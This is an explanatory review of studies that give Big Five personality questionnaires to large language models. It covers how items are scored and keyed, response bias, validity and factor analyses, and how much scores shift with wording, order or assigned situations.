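# Big Five personality traits measured in large language models

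## The Big Five and how the test is given to a language model

The Big Five are broad traits that psychologists use to describe how people's personalities differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person's scores usually come from a standard questionnaire, called an inventory, in which people rate how well short statements describe them. Since 2022 researchers have been giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and reporting the results as the model's personality. They disagree about how meaningful the word "personality" is when applied to software.

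Open people are curious and imaginative, with wide interests. Conscientious people are organised and reliable. Extraverts are talkative and energetic, agreeable people are kind and forgiving, and people high in neuroticism are anxious and tense. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits for which a high score sounds undesirable. Each trait is a continuum, and most people score near the middle.

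Psychologists began with vocabulary, assuming that a difference between people which matters to a community will sooner or later get a word in its language. They had people rate themselves and others on long lists of such words, then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together across respondents. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, but neither rating does much to predict whether they keep a tidy desk. The analyses repeatedly produced five groups, a number psychologists had not assumed in advance. The pattern of which ratings go together is called the factor structure, and finding it requires many respondents who differ from one another.

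Many of the statements, or items, that researchers give to models come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of more than two thousand items. "Make friends easily" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion. An answer of "Very Inaccurate" scores 1 point, "Very Accurate" scores 5, and the three options between them score 2, 3 and 4. "Prefer to be alone" is reverse-keyed, so the scoring is reversed and "Very Accurate" scores 1. The trait score is the sum or average of the points.

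Reverse-keyed items guard against response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. Some people, for example, agree with nearly everything. Their agreement cancels out if half the items of a scale are reverse-keyed, so they score near the middle, but if most items are keyed in the same direction, their habitual agreement is mistaken for a trait.

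Much of the work on language models relies on a 120-item inventory. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, shortened it from a 300-item version using the answers of 21,588 people, keeping 24 items for each trait. He deliberately did not balance forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where it indicates less. Forward-keyed items make up 75% of the extraversion scale and only 29% of the agreeableness scale. Johnson cared more about reliability than balance, and he had seen little convincing evidence that response bias matters much when people take personality tests.

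Reliability is how consistent a test's scores are, for example across items meant to measure the same trait. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others. Among 619,150 people who took the 120 items online, Johnson found alphas from .81 for openness to .90 for neuroticism and conscientiousness. Construct validity is whether the test measures the trait it is named after, which is harder to establish. As part of the evidence for it, Johnson compared what people say about themselves with ratings by people who know them. Even in people, for whom the method works, the two agreed only moderately. In a sample of 160, their correlation averaged .37 and ranged from .25 for agreeableness to .49 for neuroticism.

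Two works from 2022 set the pattern for testing language models. The models in them are now several generations old, but later studies kept their assumptions that a model's answers about itself measure something like what a person's answers measure, and that the resulting score describes the model and not just the test. Later sections examine those assumptions.

### The Machine Personality Inventory

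*Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Machine Personality Inventory and was presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* had already scored language models on fifty Big Five statements, ten for each trait, in April 2022. But the design of the Machine Personality Inventory is easy to follow and copy.

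"Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models" turns existing items, mostly from the IPIP and its 120- and 300-item inventories, into multiple-choice questions. Each prompt presents one item as a statement about the model, written in the second person ("You love to help others"), and asks how accurately it describes the model. The model must answer with a letter from A to E, where A is "Very Accurate" and E is "Very Inaccurate". One version of the test has 120 items and the other has about 1,000.

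Scoring follows the human rule. For a forward-keyed item, A earns 5 and E earns 1; for a reverse-keyed item, A earns 1 and E earns 5. In the data files that Jiang and colleagues released, a column marks every item as 1 or −1 for this purpose. The score on a trait is then the mean over that trait's items:

Score = (points on item 1 + points on item 2 + … + points on item N) / N

where N is 24 for each trait in the 120-item version. A score of 3 means no tendency either way.

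Under the instructions on a sample IPIP questionnaire, people describe themselves as they are now, in relation to others of the same sex and roughly the same age. The template that converts the test for models leaves out the comparison group. When a model picks "Moderately Accurate" for "You love large parties", it is unclear what group the answer is relative to.

Jiang and colleagues measured consistency as well as the mean score. A mean alone does not show that a model has a personality, since random answers also produce one. They could not use Cronbach's alpha, which needs many respondents who differ, because each model gave only one set of answers. They ran the models at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always outputs its most likely continuation. A later validation study of 18 models tried to supply the missing variation. Jiang and colleagues instead used the standard deviation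 of a model's scores across the items of a trait. A model with a stable tendency towards extraversion should score high on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so the deviation should be small. For comparison, they computed the mean and standard deviation for each of Johnson's 619,150 respondents and averaged them. The human standard deviations averaged about 1 on every trait.

They tested three base models (BART, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX) and three instruction-tuned models (T0++, Alpaca and OpenAI's GPT-3.5). A base model has been through one stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is then trained further to follow instructions as an assistant.

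BART's results best illustrate what we can and cannot learn from the scores. On openness it scored a mean of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.00, the same result a respondent would get by answering "Very Accurate" to every item. Johnson's openness scale has twelve forward-keyed and twelve reverse-keyed items, so twelve of those answers would score 5 and twelve would score 1. The mean would be 3, and every answer would lie exactly 2 points from it, giving a standard deviation of 2, the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 5.

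The same arithmetic works for the unbalanced scales. If a share p of the items is forward-keyed, a respondent who always picks "Very Accurate" gets a mean of 1 + 4p and a standard deviation of 4√(p(1 − p)). The table compares these predictions with some of the published results. Each cell gives the mean, then the standard deviation.

| Trait | Forward-keyed items, of 24 | "Very Accurate" every time | BART | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca | Human average |
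|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 12 | 3.00 / 2.00 | 3.00 / 2.00 | 3.50 / 1.76 | 3.58 / 1.08 | 3.44 / 1.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 11 | 2.83 / 1.99 | 2.83 / 1.99 | 3.83 / 1.52 | 3.75 / 0.97 | 3.60 / 0.99 |
| Extraversion | 18 | 4.00 / 1.73 | 4.00 / 1.73 | 4.00 / 1.53 | 4.00 / 1.00 | 3.41 / 1.03 |
| Agreeableness | 7 | 2.17 / 1.82 | 2.17 / 1.82 | 3.58 / 1.22 | 3.50 / 0.87 | 3.66 / 1.02 |
| Neuroticism | 17 | 3.83 / 1.82 | 3.83 / 1.82 | 3.12 / 1.69 | 2.75 / 0.88 | 2.80 / 1.03 |

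All ten of BART's numbers match to the second decimal. Its profile (outgoing, disagreeable, rather neurotic) reflects how Johnson keyed the items, and any respondent that repeated BART's answer for every item would get the same one. BART, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca all score exactly 4.00 on extraversion, so the means cannot distinguish a model whose answers depend on the question from one whose answers don't.

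The standard deviation can reveal when a model gives the same answer to every item, at least in BART's case. Jiang and colleagues anticipated this, warning that such a model will show high variance because of the mixed keying. But they also note that a model that always picks the middle option has a standard deviation of zero and a mean of 3, which looks perfectly consistent but shows no tendency. They therefore look for a low standard deviation together with a mean well away from 3.

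GPT-3.5 does badly by that criterion, although the paper credits both it and Alpaca with human-level consistency on all five traits. The claim is fair for Alpaca, whose deviations run from 0.87 to 1.08, but GPT-3.5's run from 1.22 to 1.76, and none is close to the human figure. Picking among the five options at random would give a deviation of about 1.41, which GPT-3.5 exceeds on four of the five traits. Its average deviation across the traits is 1.54, compared with 1.33 for GPT-NeoX, a base model of the sort the paper describes as lacking a stable personality. The longer test doesn't support the claim either, since GPT-3.5's deviations on the 1,000 items are still between 1.40 and 1.73.

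GPT-3.5's mean scores do look human, with four of the five falling within about a third of a point of the human average. But an average over hundreds of thousands of people is not the profile of anyone in particular, and Jiang and colleagues say that means should not decide the matter. They also asked GPT-3.5 to explain its choices, and the explanations fitted the answers. For example, given the statement that it has a vivid imagination, it chose "Very Accurate" and wrote about coming up with creative ideas. This is decent evidence that the model understood the items, which BART apparently did not, but much weaker evidence that the answers describe a lasting disposition, because a fluent model can write a sensible justification for nearly any option. Even so, they concluded that instruction-tuned models exhibit personality, by which they meant human-like patterns of behaviour and not consciousness,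 and then changed GPT-3.5's scores through prompts.

### Tests written by a language model

An existing inventory has a few hundred items at most. Also in 2022, in work from the AI company Anthropic, Perez and colleagues got around this limit by having a language model write the test statements. The resulting collections of statements are usually called persona datasets. A persona is the character a model presents, either by default or because of a prompt or training.

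In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) describe 133 such sets, which range from personality traits to political and religious views and unsafe behaviour. Each set holds 500 statements that express a disposition and 500 that express its opposite. In the agreeableness set, "It is important to be kind" counts towards the trait and "I am cold and aloof" counts against it. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) count 8,000 yes-or-no questions in the personality part of the collection, which covers the Big Five and three socially unwelcome traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). At 1,000 questions per trait, 5,000 of them cover the Big Five.

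The model is asked whether it would say each statement. Answering "yes" to a statement that expresses the trait, or "no" to one that expresses its opposite, counts towards the trait. A model that answers "yes" to everything therefore scores at the midpoint on every trait, so the keying problem seen with BART could not occur here.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Miehling and colleagues take whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable as the model's answer to each statement, without requiring it to write anything. They weight each answer by 2(c − 0.5), where c is a confidence value between 0.5 and 1. This value is an estimate, from a preference model (a model trained to predict human judgements of text), of how likely the statement's label is to be right. "I am cold and aloof" has a c of about 0.976 and so a weight of 0.95, while a statement with a c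 of 0.5 gets no weight. The resulting score estimates the probability that the model answers in the direction of the trait. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 0.98 on agreeableness, 0.97 on openness, 0.96 on conscientiousness and 0.71 on extraversion. Its successor of the same size, Llama 3.1, scored 0.86 on agreeableness and 0.53 on extraversion.

Forcing a model to answer yes or no can hide how it would respond in its own words. One of the agreeableness statements is "I often start arguments with people". When Miehling and colleagues turned it into an open question, Llama 3 replied that it was a digital AI assistant and had no personal interactions or arguments with anyone. The same model scores 98% for agreeableness on the yes-or-no test. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and point out that scoring open answers means using a second model as judge, which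 has its own biases.

The larger difference from an inventory is in how the items were validated. Thousands of people had answered the IPIP items before Johnson selected 120 of them, and he kept items whose answers correlated with answers to other items on the same trait. He then checked that the resulting scales agreed with an established commercial inventory and with the opinions of acquaintances. A statement in the persona datasets has a label and a model's confidence in that label, which show that the statement sounds agreeable, for example. Inclusion didn't require evidence that agreeable people endorse the statement more than others do, or that answers to the thousand statements in a set correlate with one another. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort the statements by facet, the narrower components that make up each trait, and found that the sets covered the facets less evenly than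 their own test did (61.1 against 71.9 on their index of diversity).

Researchers still use the persona sets, often for purposes other than measuring personality. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used them to build steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. For several sets, the vectors had a weak effect, or had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the inputs. One explanation Tan and colleagues considered was that the datasets are too small or of low quality. In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used 26 of the sets, including extraversion, for the same kind of work in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*.

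Lee and colleagues compared professionally validated questionnaires with model-written statements on eight models, most of them small, and found that the model-written statements mostly did better. They changed the prompt template, the order of the options and the wording of the items, and counted how often the answer changed. On average, answers changed 30% of the time for the model-written Perez sets, 41% for the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 44% for the 300-item IPIP inventory. The human inventories did slightly better only when items were reworded. Some of the gap probably comes from the answer format, since a yes-or-no answer can change to only one other value, while a five-point rating can change to four. Still, the validation that Johnson and others did with people gave the inventories no visible advantage in consistency when language models answered them. Models also refused fewer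 of the model-written questions when they could answer freely, 42% against 54% and 50% for the two inventories.

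## Do the questionnaires measure a trait in models?

Checking what a personality test measures requires many respondents who differ, but a language model gives nearly the same answers each time it gets the same prompt. Some researchers therefore have one model answer as many different characters. Others test dozens of models and treat each as a single respondent, and the two groups have reached opposite conclusions.

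### One model, many characters

The strongest evidence for validity comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge. The study tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each model answered two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 11 scales measuring characteristics that correlate with personality in people, such as aggression and creativity.

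Every prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched a short biography, such as that of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli and never met their father. The researchers combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five wordings of the answer scale, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items. The researchers presented each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and recorded the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

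The larger instruction-tuned models answered very consistently. On the IPIP-NEO, Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.95 to 0.98 for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, but it was mostly close to zero for the Llama 2 base models. Serapio-García and colleagues then looked for three kinds of evidence that the scores measured the intended traits.

Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree. A character who scores high on IPIP-NEO extraversion should also score high on BFI extraversion. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between the two tests was 0.90 for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. For the six base models, it was between −0.01 and 0.05.

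Discriminant validity means that scores on a test of one trait do not correlate too strongly with scores for other traits. For example, IPIP-NEO extraversion should correlate much less with BFI agreeableness than with BFI extraversion. The researchers required the average gap between correlations for matching traits and those for non-matching traits to be at least 0.40.

| Model | Same trait, two inventories | Different traits | Average gap |
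|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

GPT-3.5 passes the convergence test but fails the discrimination test, because its agreeable characters also tend to be conscientious, outgoing and so on. The models that pass share some of this problem. Their correlations between different traits average about 0.4, while Serapio-García and colleagues describe the human traits as only weakly correlated.

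A questionnaire has criterion validity if its scores correlate with separate measures of things that should be related to the trait. Conscientious people tend to value achievement and conformity, and Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated 0.74 and 0.73 with its scores for those values. But the separate measures in this part of the experiment were also questionnaires, answered by the same model with the same biography in its prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that the shared method might explain some of the correlation, and they also compared the personality scores with social media posts that the models wrote.

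The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 1,250 respondents share 50 biographies, each used 25 times. Serapio-García and colleagues gave this as one reason for not relying on factor analysis. The main result would still hold with only 50 independent cases, since a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.94.

A harder problem is that the variation may come from the biographies, some of which all but state a trait. One character is "usually very shy", and another says people notice how organised they are. A model that is given "usually very shy" and then rates itself low on being talkative and on being the life of the party has interpreted the description correctly and answered consistently with it. This is a real ability that the base models lack, but the trait was already in the prompt.

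Validity improved with instruction tuning and, among instruction-tuned models, with size, which fits this reading. Serapio-García and colleagues noted that validity rose along with reading comprehension and reasoning, and suggested that the same mechanisms were responsible. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) relies on a similar ability. Models received 816 real people's answers to a Big Five scale and filled in nine other psychological scales on their behalf.

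The peer-reviewed version of the validation study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It reports that the measurements are reliable and valid for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", which is a narrower claim than in the headlines about the study. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García said that whether the models have a personality at all is "a loaded question".

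### Many models, no characters

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested whether models' scores differed because of a trait or because of response bias. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models in their default state, without biographies, counted each model as one respondent, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

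They assume that each answer has four ingredients:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and b is the respondent's bias towards high or low answers. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean raw answer to forward-keyed items, F, is then θ + b, and the mean raw answer to reverse-keyed items, R, is 2m − θ + b. Half the difference between them gives the trait, and half the sum gives the bias:

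trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A model might average 4.0 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The forward-keyed items alone would give it a score of 4.0 and make it look outgoing, while the reverse-keyed items alone would give it 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and make it look reserved. The trait estimate is the average of these two scores, 3.2, which is barely above the midpoint of 3. The two raw averages have a mean of 3.8, so the model's bias is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8.

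Most inventories fall between those extremes. If the same model had the same trait level and bias on every trait, it would score 3.6 on extraversion in Johnson's 120-item version, where three-quarters of the extraversion items are forward-keyed, and about 2.9 on agreeableness, where 29% are. This apparent personality difference would come entirely from the keying. BART's profile in the Machine Personality Inventory is the limiting case, with a trait estimate of 3 on every scale and the largest possible bias, 2.

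Meyer and colleagues correlated F with R to find out whether respondents in a group differ mainly in the trait or in bias. The correlation r is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because respondents with a high F then have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Under the model's assumptions, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance.

| Trait | r, 56 models | r, without 5 constant responders | r, people |
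|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

The signs are opposite on every trait. Bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models, most of them small, each gave the same number to all 300 items, as BART had in effect done. Without those five, bias still accounts for roughly 78–87% of the variation between models.

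A bias share of 84% means that bias accounts for 84% of the variation in scores between models, not 84% of any one model's score. The share can be high because the biases are large or because the models hardly differ in the trait. Both seem to be true here, since the trait estimates cluster near the midpoint while the biases spread widely in both directions. This spread also makes flattery an unlikely explanation, because a habit of agreeing with the user would push every model towards "yes", and some lean towards "no". Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes the bias.

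Bias also makes some tests look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks that measure willingness to take risks, some of which have no reverse-keyed items. On scales with few or none, the models' answers to different items were correlated, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the correlation between items dropped to about zero, and one alpha was −0.52. Across all 29 measures, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

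If some models favour high numbers and others favour low ones, all the forward-keyed items will correlate with one another regardless of their content. Reverse-scoring half of the items makes their correlations with the other half negative, which lowers the average correlation. Johnson's preference for reliability over balanced keying was defensible for people, whose bias is small, but it is a poor choice for language models because a high alpha is least informative on unbalanced scales.

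The relationship persisted when the researchers changed how they presented the items, extracted the answers and ordered the options. It was no weaker in the larger half of the models. Models handle negation unreliably, and many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", but leaving out the negated items hardly changed the Big Five correlations.

Better models have less bias, but size made little difference among the 46 open models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare models with the average of all the people, and by that standard every group of models is clearly more biased. They point out that averaging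 removes noise from the human figures. But it also cancels out the opposite biases of people who habitually agree and people who habitually disagree, so it is a demanding standard for a single model.

### Looking for the five factors

If the inventories measured the same traits in models as in people, the models' answers should form the same five groups. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Personality Without Persons?*, using 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) similarly found that the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires varied mainly along a single dimension.

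Traits could merge because of response bias, or because models have a general habit of giving the answer that sounds good. Meyer and colleagues' equations would count the effect of such a habit as trait variance, because a model giving good-sounding answers on neuroticism would rate the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool" high and the forward-keyed "I worry about things" low. So both large comparisons found that the Big Five do not separate models well, but possibly for different reasons.

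Having models play characters helps only partly. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave 100 short biographies to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and none of the models reproduced the human grouping of items. Without biographies or some other prompt to vary the answers, there was too little variation to run the analysis. The average alphas with biographies looked good, at 0.70 to 0.94, but alpha assumes that the items of a scale reflect one underlying factor, and this assumption fitted the models' answers badly. The human data also missed the conventional thresholds for a good fit, though they came closer once the analysis allowed for narrower components within each trait.

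*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) repeated part of the Google DeepMind and Cambridge design on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did fairly well with generic biographies, but its trait scores were too strongly correlated with each other and the neuroticism items did not form a coherent factor. Both models did much worse when the prompts described real survey respondents, mostly by their demographics. With those prompts, only three or four of the 13 scales reached an alpha of 0.70.

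The original study found a more favourable result, though Serapio-García and colleagues presented the analysis with great caution. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the factor expected from human data, compared with fewer than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and the instruction-tuned Mixtral. The best models can apparently keep the five traits partly separate when they play characters, though the traits still blend a good deal.

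### Why both results can be right

The 300-item IPIP-NEO shows the sharpest contrast between a model playing characters and models answering as themselves. The test is close to balanced, with 40–60% of the items in each scale reverse-keyed, so differences in response bias cannot produce a high alpha. When GPT-4o plays 50 characters, alpha is at least 0.95. When 56 models answer as themselves, the items of balanced scales hardly correlate. The characters therefore differ in how they describe themselves, while the models differ mostly in which end of the response scale they favour.

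Correlations within one model also cannot detect a bias that stays the same from character to character. Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with items more than their content warranted. It scored 0.6 on their measure of this bias, which is equivalent to 0.3 on Meyer and colleagues' measure because Sühr's values are twice as large. If GPT-4 added 0.3 to every answer whichever character it was playing, every correlation would stay the same. A model could therefore pass all three validity checks even if its scores on an unbalanced scale were consistently too high or too low.

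So the validation experiment supports comparing one character with another, at least in the best models. It does not support the more common practice of giving a chatbot a questionnaire with no biography and reporting the result as its personality, because a model's ability to answer convincingly as different characters tells us little about the model itself.

Sühr and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the unsettled question of whether a language model is an individual or a population from which each prompt draws an individual. The validation experiment requires the model to be something like a population. Meyer and colleagues treat it as an individual, arguing that a deployed model's default behaviour matters most for its actual use, but they accept that this choice is open to dispute. *LLMs Aren't Human*, an earlier 2026 paper by Zierahn's team, questions whether the concept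 of personality applies to models at all. The team compared models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the responses fully met none.

The evidence against a default personality has gaps, especially for the models people use most. The panel included only ten proprietary models, which Meyer and colleagues say are too few for a separate statistical analysis, and these had the weakest bias. Half of the panel had no more than about 7.5 billion parameters. The inventory may also miss stable dispositions that models have, because many items presuppose a body or a social life ("I like to go to parties"). Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions.

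Zierahn and colleagues' results weaken the case for blaming the items. They assessed five inventories for content validity, meaning whether the items suit what they are supposed to describe. The original human items fell short, but items adapted for language models could reach an acceptable standard. When they gave the best inventory to the 244 models, the scores still did not distinguish the models from each other or the traits from each other.

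Small differences between models are hard to interpret, because even a good questionnaire would find little difference if companies train their assistants towards much the same character. Meyer and colleagues' trait estimates are evidence against this explanation for most of the models they tested. Models that share a good character should score well above the midpoint on agreeableness, but these cluster near it. There is not yet enough data to tell whether the explanation holds for the leading proprietary models.

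## How much do scores shift with the conditions of testing?

Researchers who call a model's personality "stable" or "unstable" are often testing different things. Some repeat the same prompt and compare the scores. Others reword or reorder the items while trying to keep their meaning the same, and others tell the model that it is in a new situation. If a score changes just because the items are in a different order, something is wrong with the measurement, but a change that occurs because the prompt says the model has lost its job is much harder to interpret.

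### Repeating the same test

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs of the same test can differ. In recent models the differences are small. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) gave GPT-5 the BFI twenty times, and the standard deviations of its trait scores were between 0.16 and 0.37 on the five-point scale. The standard deviations between people are 0.66 to 0.90.

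*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer test, with 157 items from seven questionnaires. One questionnaire covered the Big Five, and the others covered subjects such as moral values and sadistic impulses. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each answered all the items five times in Chinese and five times in English, with every item sent as a separate request.

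The researchers then trained classifiers to identify which model had given a set of answers. On runs not used in training, the best classifier was right about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy fell to at most 78% when a classifier trained on English answers was tested on Chinese ones, and 73% in the other direction. Each model's answers therefore have a recognisable pattern that partly persists across languages.

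A classifier can tell models apart by any quirk in their 157 answers, so a habit of choosing 4 would help it as much as a personality trait would. Classifiers given only a record of which items a model had failed to answer were still right 67–78% of the time. Models can therefore be easy to tell apart even though Zierahn and colleagues found that their trait scores barely differ.

Shao and colleagues tried each item up to five times and still got no valid answer for 13.32% of all items and 17.76% of those on the Big Five questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81% of all items unanswered, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite only 1.94%. About a quarter of the extraversion items went unanswered, compared with fewer than 3.4% of those on sadistic impulses. These figures include both refusals and answers in the wrong format, and some models may have reached the 32-token limit on replies before giving an answer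 (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers averaged whichever items had valid answers, so two models' extraversion scores may be based on different questions.

Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2, for example, left 34% unanswered in English and 6% in Chinese. Extraversion scores tended to be higher in Chinese, while agreeableness, openness and emotional stability scores tended to be lower. The models may describe themselves differently in the two languages, or the translated items may differ slightly in meaning. This design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

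### Changing the wording and the order

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how scores vary across equivalent prompts. The researchers gave over two dozen models the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and collected more than two million responses. They shuffled the items into 250 orders and used a language model to write 100 paraphrases of each item. Two of the researchers checked the paraphrases. Most of the experiments ran at temperature 0.

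The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to one item across runs. It was lower in larger models, but exceeded 0.3 on the five-point scale even in those with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. This inconsistency is real but modest, and it matters less for a trait score, which averages about nine BFI items. The trait score's standard deviation would be about 0.3/√9 = 0.1 if the items vary independently, but could stay near 0.3 if they all move together.

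The order of the items affected scores only when the model could see its earlier answers, because shuffling doesn't change the prompt when each item comes in a fresh conversation. Keeping the earlier answers in view made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Paraphrasing significantly increased the variation only in the larger models.

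Step-by-step reasoning before each answer often made the answers vary more. These experiments ran at temperature 0.6, so the models chose words partly at random. Reasoning adds more of these random choices, and one different word early on can lead to a different argument and then a different rating. In several models, reasoning also raised the probability of the chosen answer, so a model can be more confident in each answer even though it is less likely to repeat it.

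Scores were no steadier when Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to suit language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". They had not validated the rewritten questionnaires, but the result suggests that the variation does not arise only because items written for people make little sense for software.

They conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", and warn about using them for therapy and medical or legal advice. This conclusion goes well beyond what they measured. A model that alternates between 4 and 5 on "is talkative" might still write replies of consistent length. They concede that self-reports may not capture how a model behaves, and cite evidence on both sides. To support the conclusion, they would need to show that models with more erratic answers also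 behave more erratically.

The greater consistency of large models is also hard to interpret. Their scores are closer to the ends of the scale, where answers have less room to vary, and Tosato and colleagues note that this may explain the consistency.

Shao and colleagues also tried a second version of their instructions. GPT-5.4's scores changed little, and some other models' scores changed more. But the researchers ran the second version two months after the first, so updates to the models could account for part of the difference.

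### Putting the model in a new situation

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' scores change after events that change people's. It used an inventory on which each trait can score up to 60 points. The models took it once without any context and again after a prompt placed them somewhere, such as a bar or an office, or gave them a life event, such as a marriage or the loss of a job. With a divorce in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. The average change across the five traits was 1.46 standard deviations, compared with about 0.05 in studies of people who had divorced.

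The wording of the prompt probably explains much of this shift. The prompt tells the model that it is going through the event and adds, "Immerse yourself fully in this situation". It also includes the model's previous scores and some of its previous answers, then asks it to retake the test "under this new situation". Most people given those instructions would assume that the experimenter wanted different answers. GPT-4o-mini answered as a person going through a divorce might, so the change in its scores looks more like compliance with the prompt than instability.

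The comparison with people is also uneven, because the people had lived through a divorce while the models were asked to act one out. The standard deviation for people measures how much individuals differ, and a single model has no such population. Dividing the same change in points by a different kind of spread can make it look much larger or smaller.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the compliance reading. GPT-4o-mini scored about 55 out of 60 on neuroticism when the prompt assigned it high neuroticism and about 14 when the prompt assigned it low neuroticism. Adding a divorce to the prompt raised the low score by about 6 points and lowered the high one by nearly 3. The model seems to have combined two descriptions of a character, and the high score had little room to rise.

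A better test of instability would change the context without changing the model's role. For example, a user could mention their divorce and then ask the assistant to describe itself. A model's compliance with an assigned role still matters in practice, because companion apps often put a character and a history in the prompt. A score obtained without them may be a poor guide to how the model will present itself in such an app.

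A persona can also fade without any instruction to change. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits, and had each talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner. ADHD is not one of the Big Five, but the design is useful because it compared the models' self-ratings with observers' ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 36. The observers were three of the same seven models, which rated the text without seeing the persona instructions.

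Between turns 6 and 18, the average self-report of the high-ADHD personas barely changed, from 28.2 to 28.4, while the observers' rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For the moderate personas, the self-report stayed at 16.8 and the observers' rating fell from 13.2 to 10.8. Among the high-ADHD personas, the observers' rating fell by 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 5.5 for GPT 5.1.

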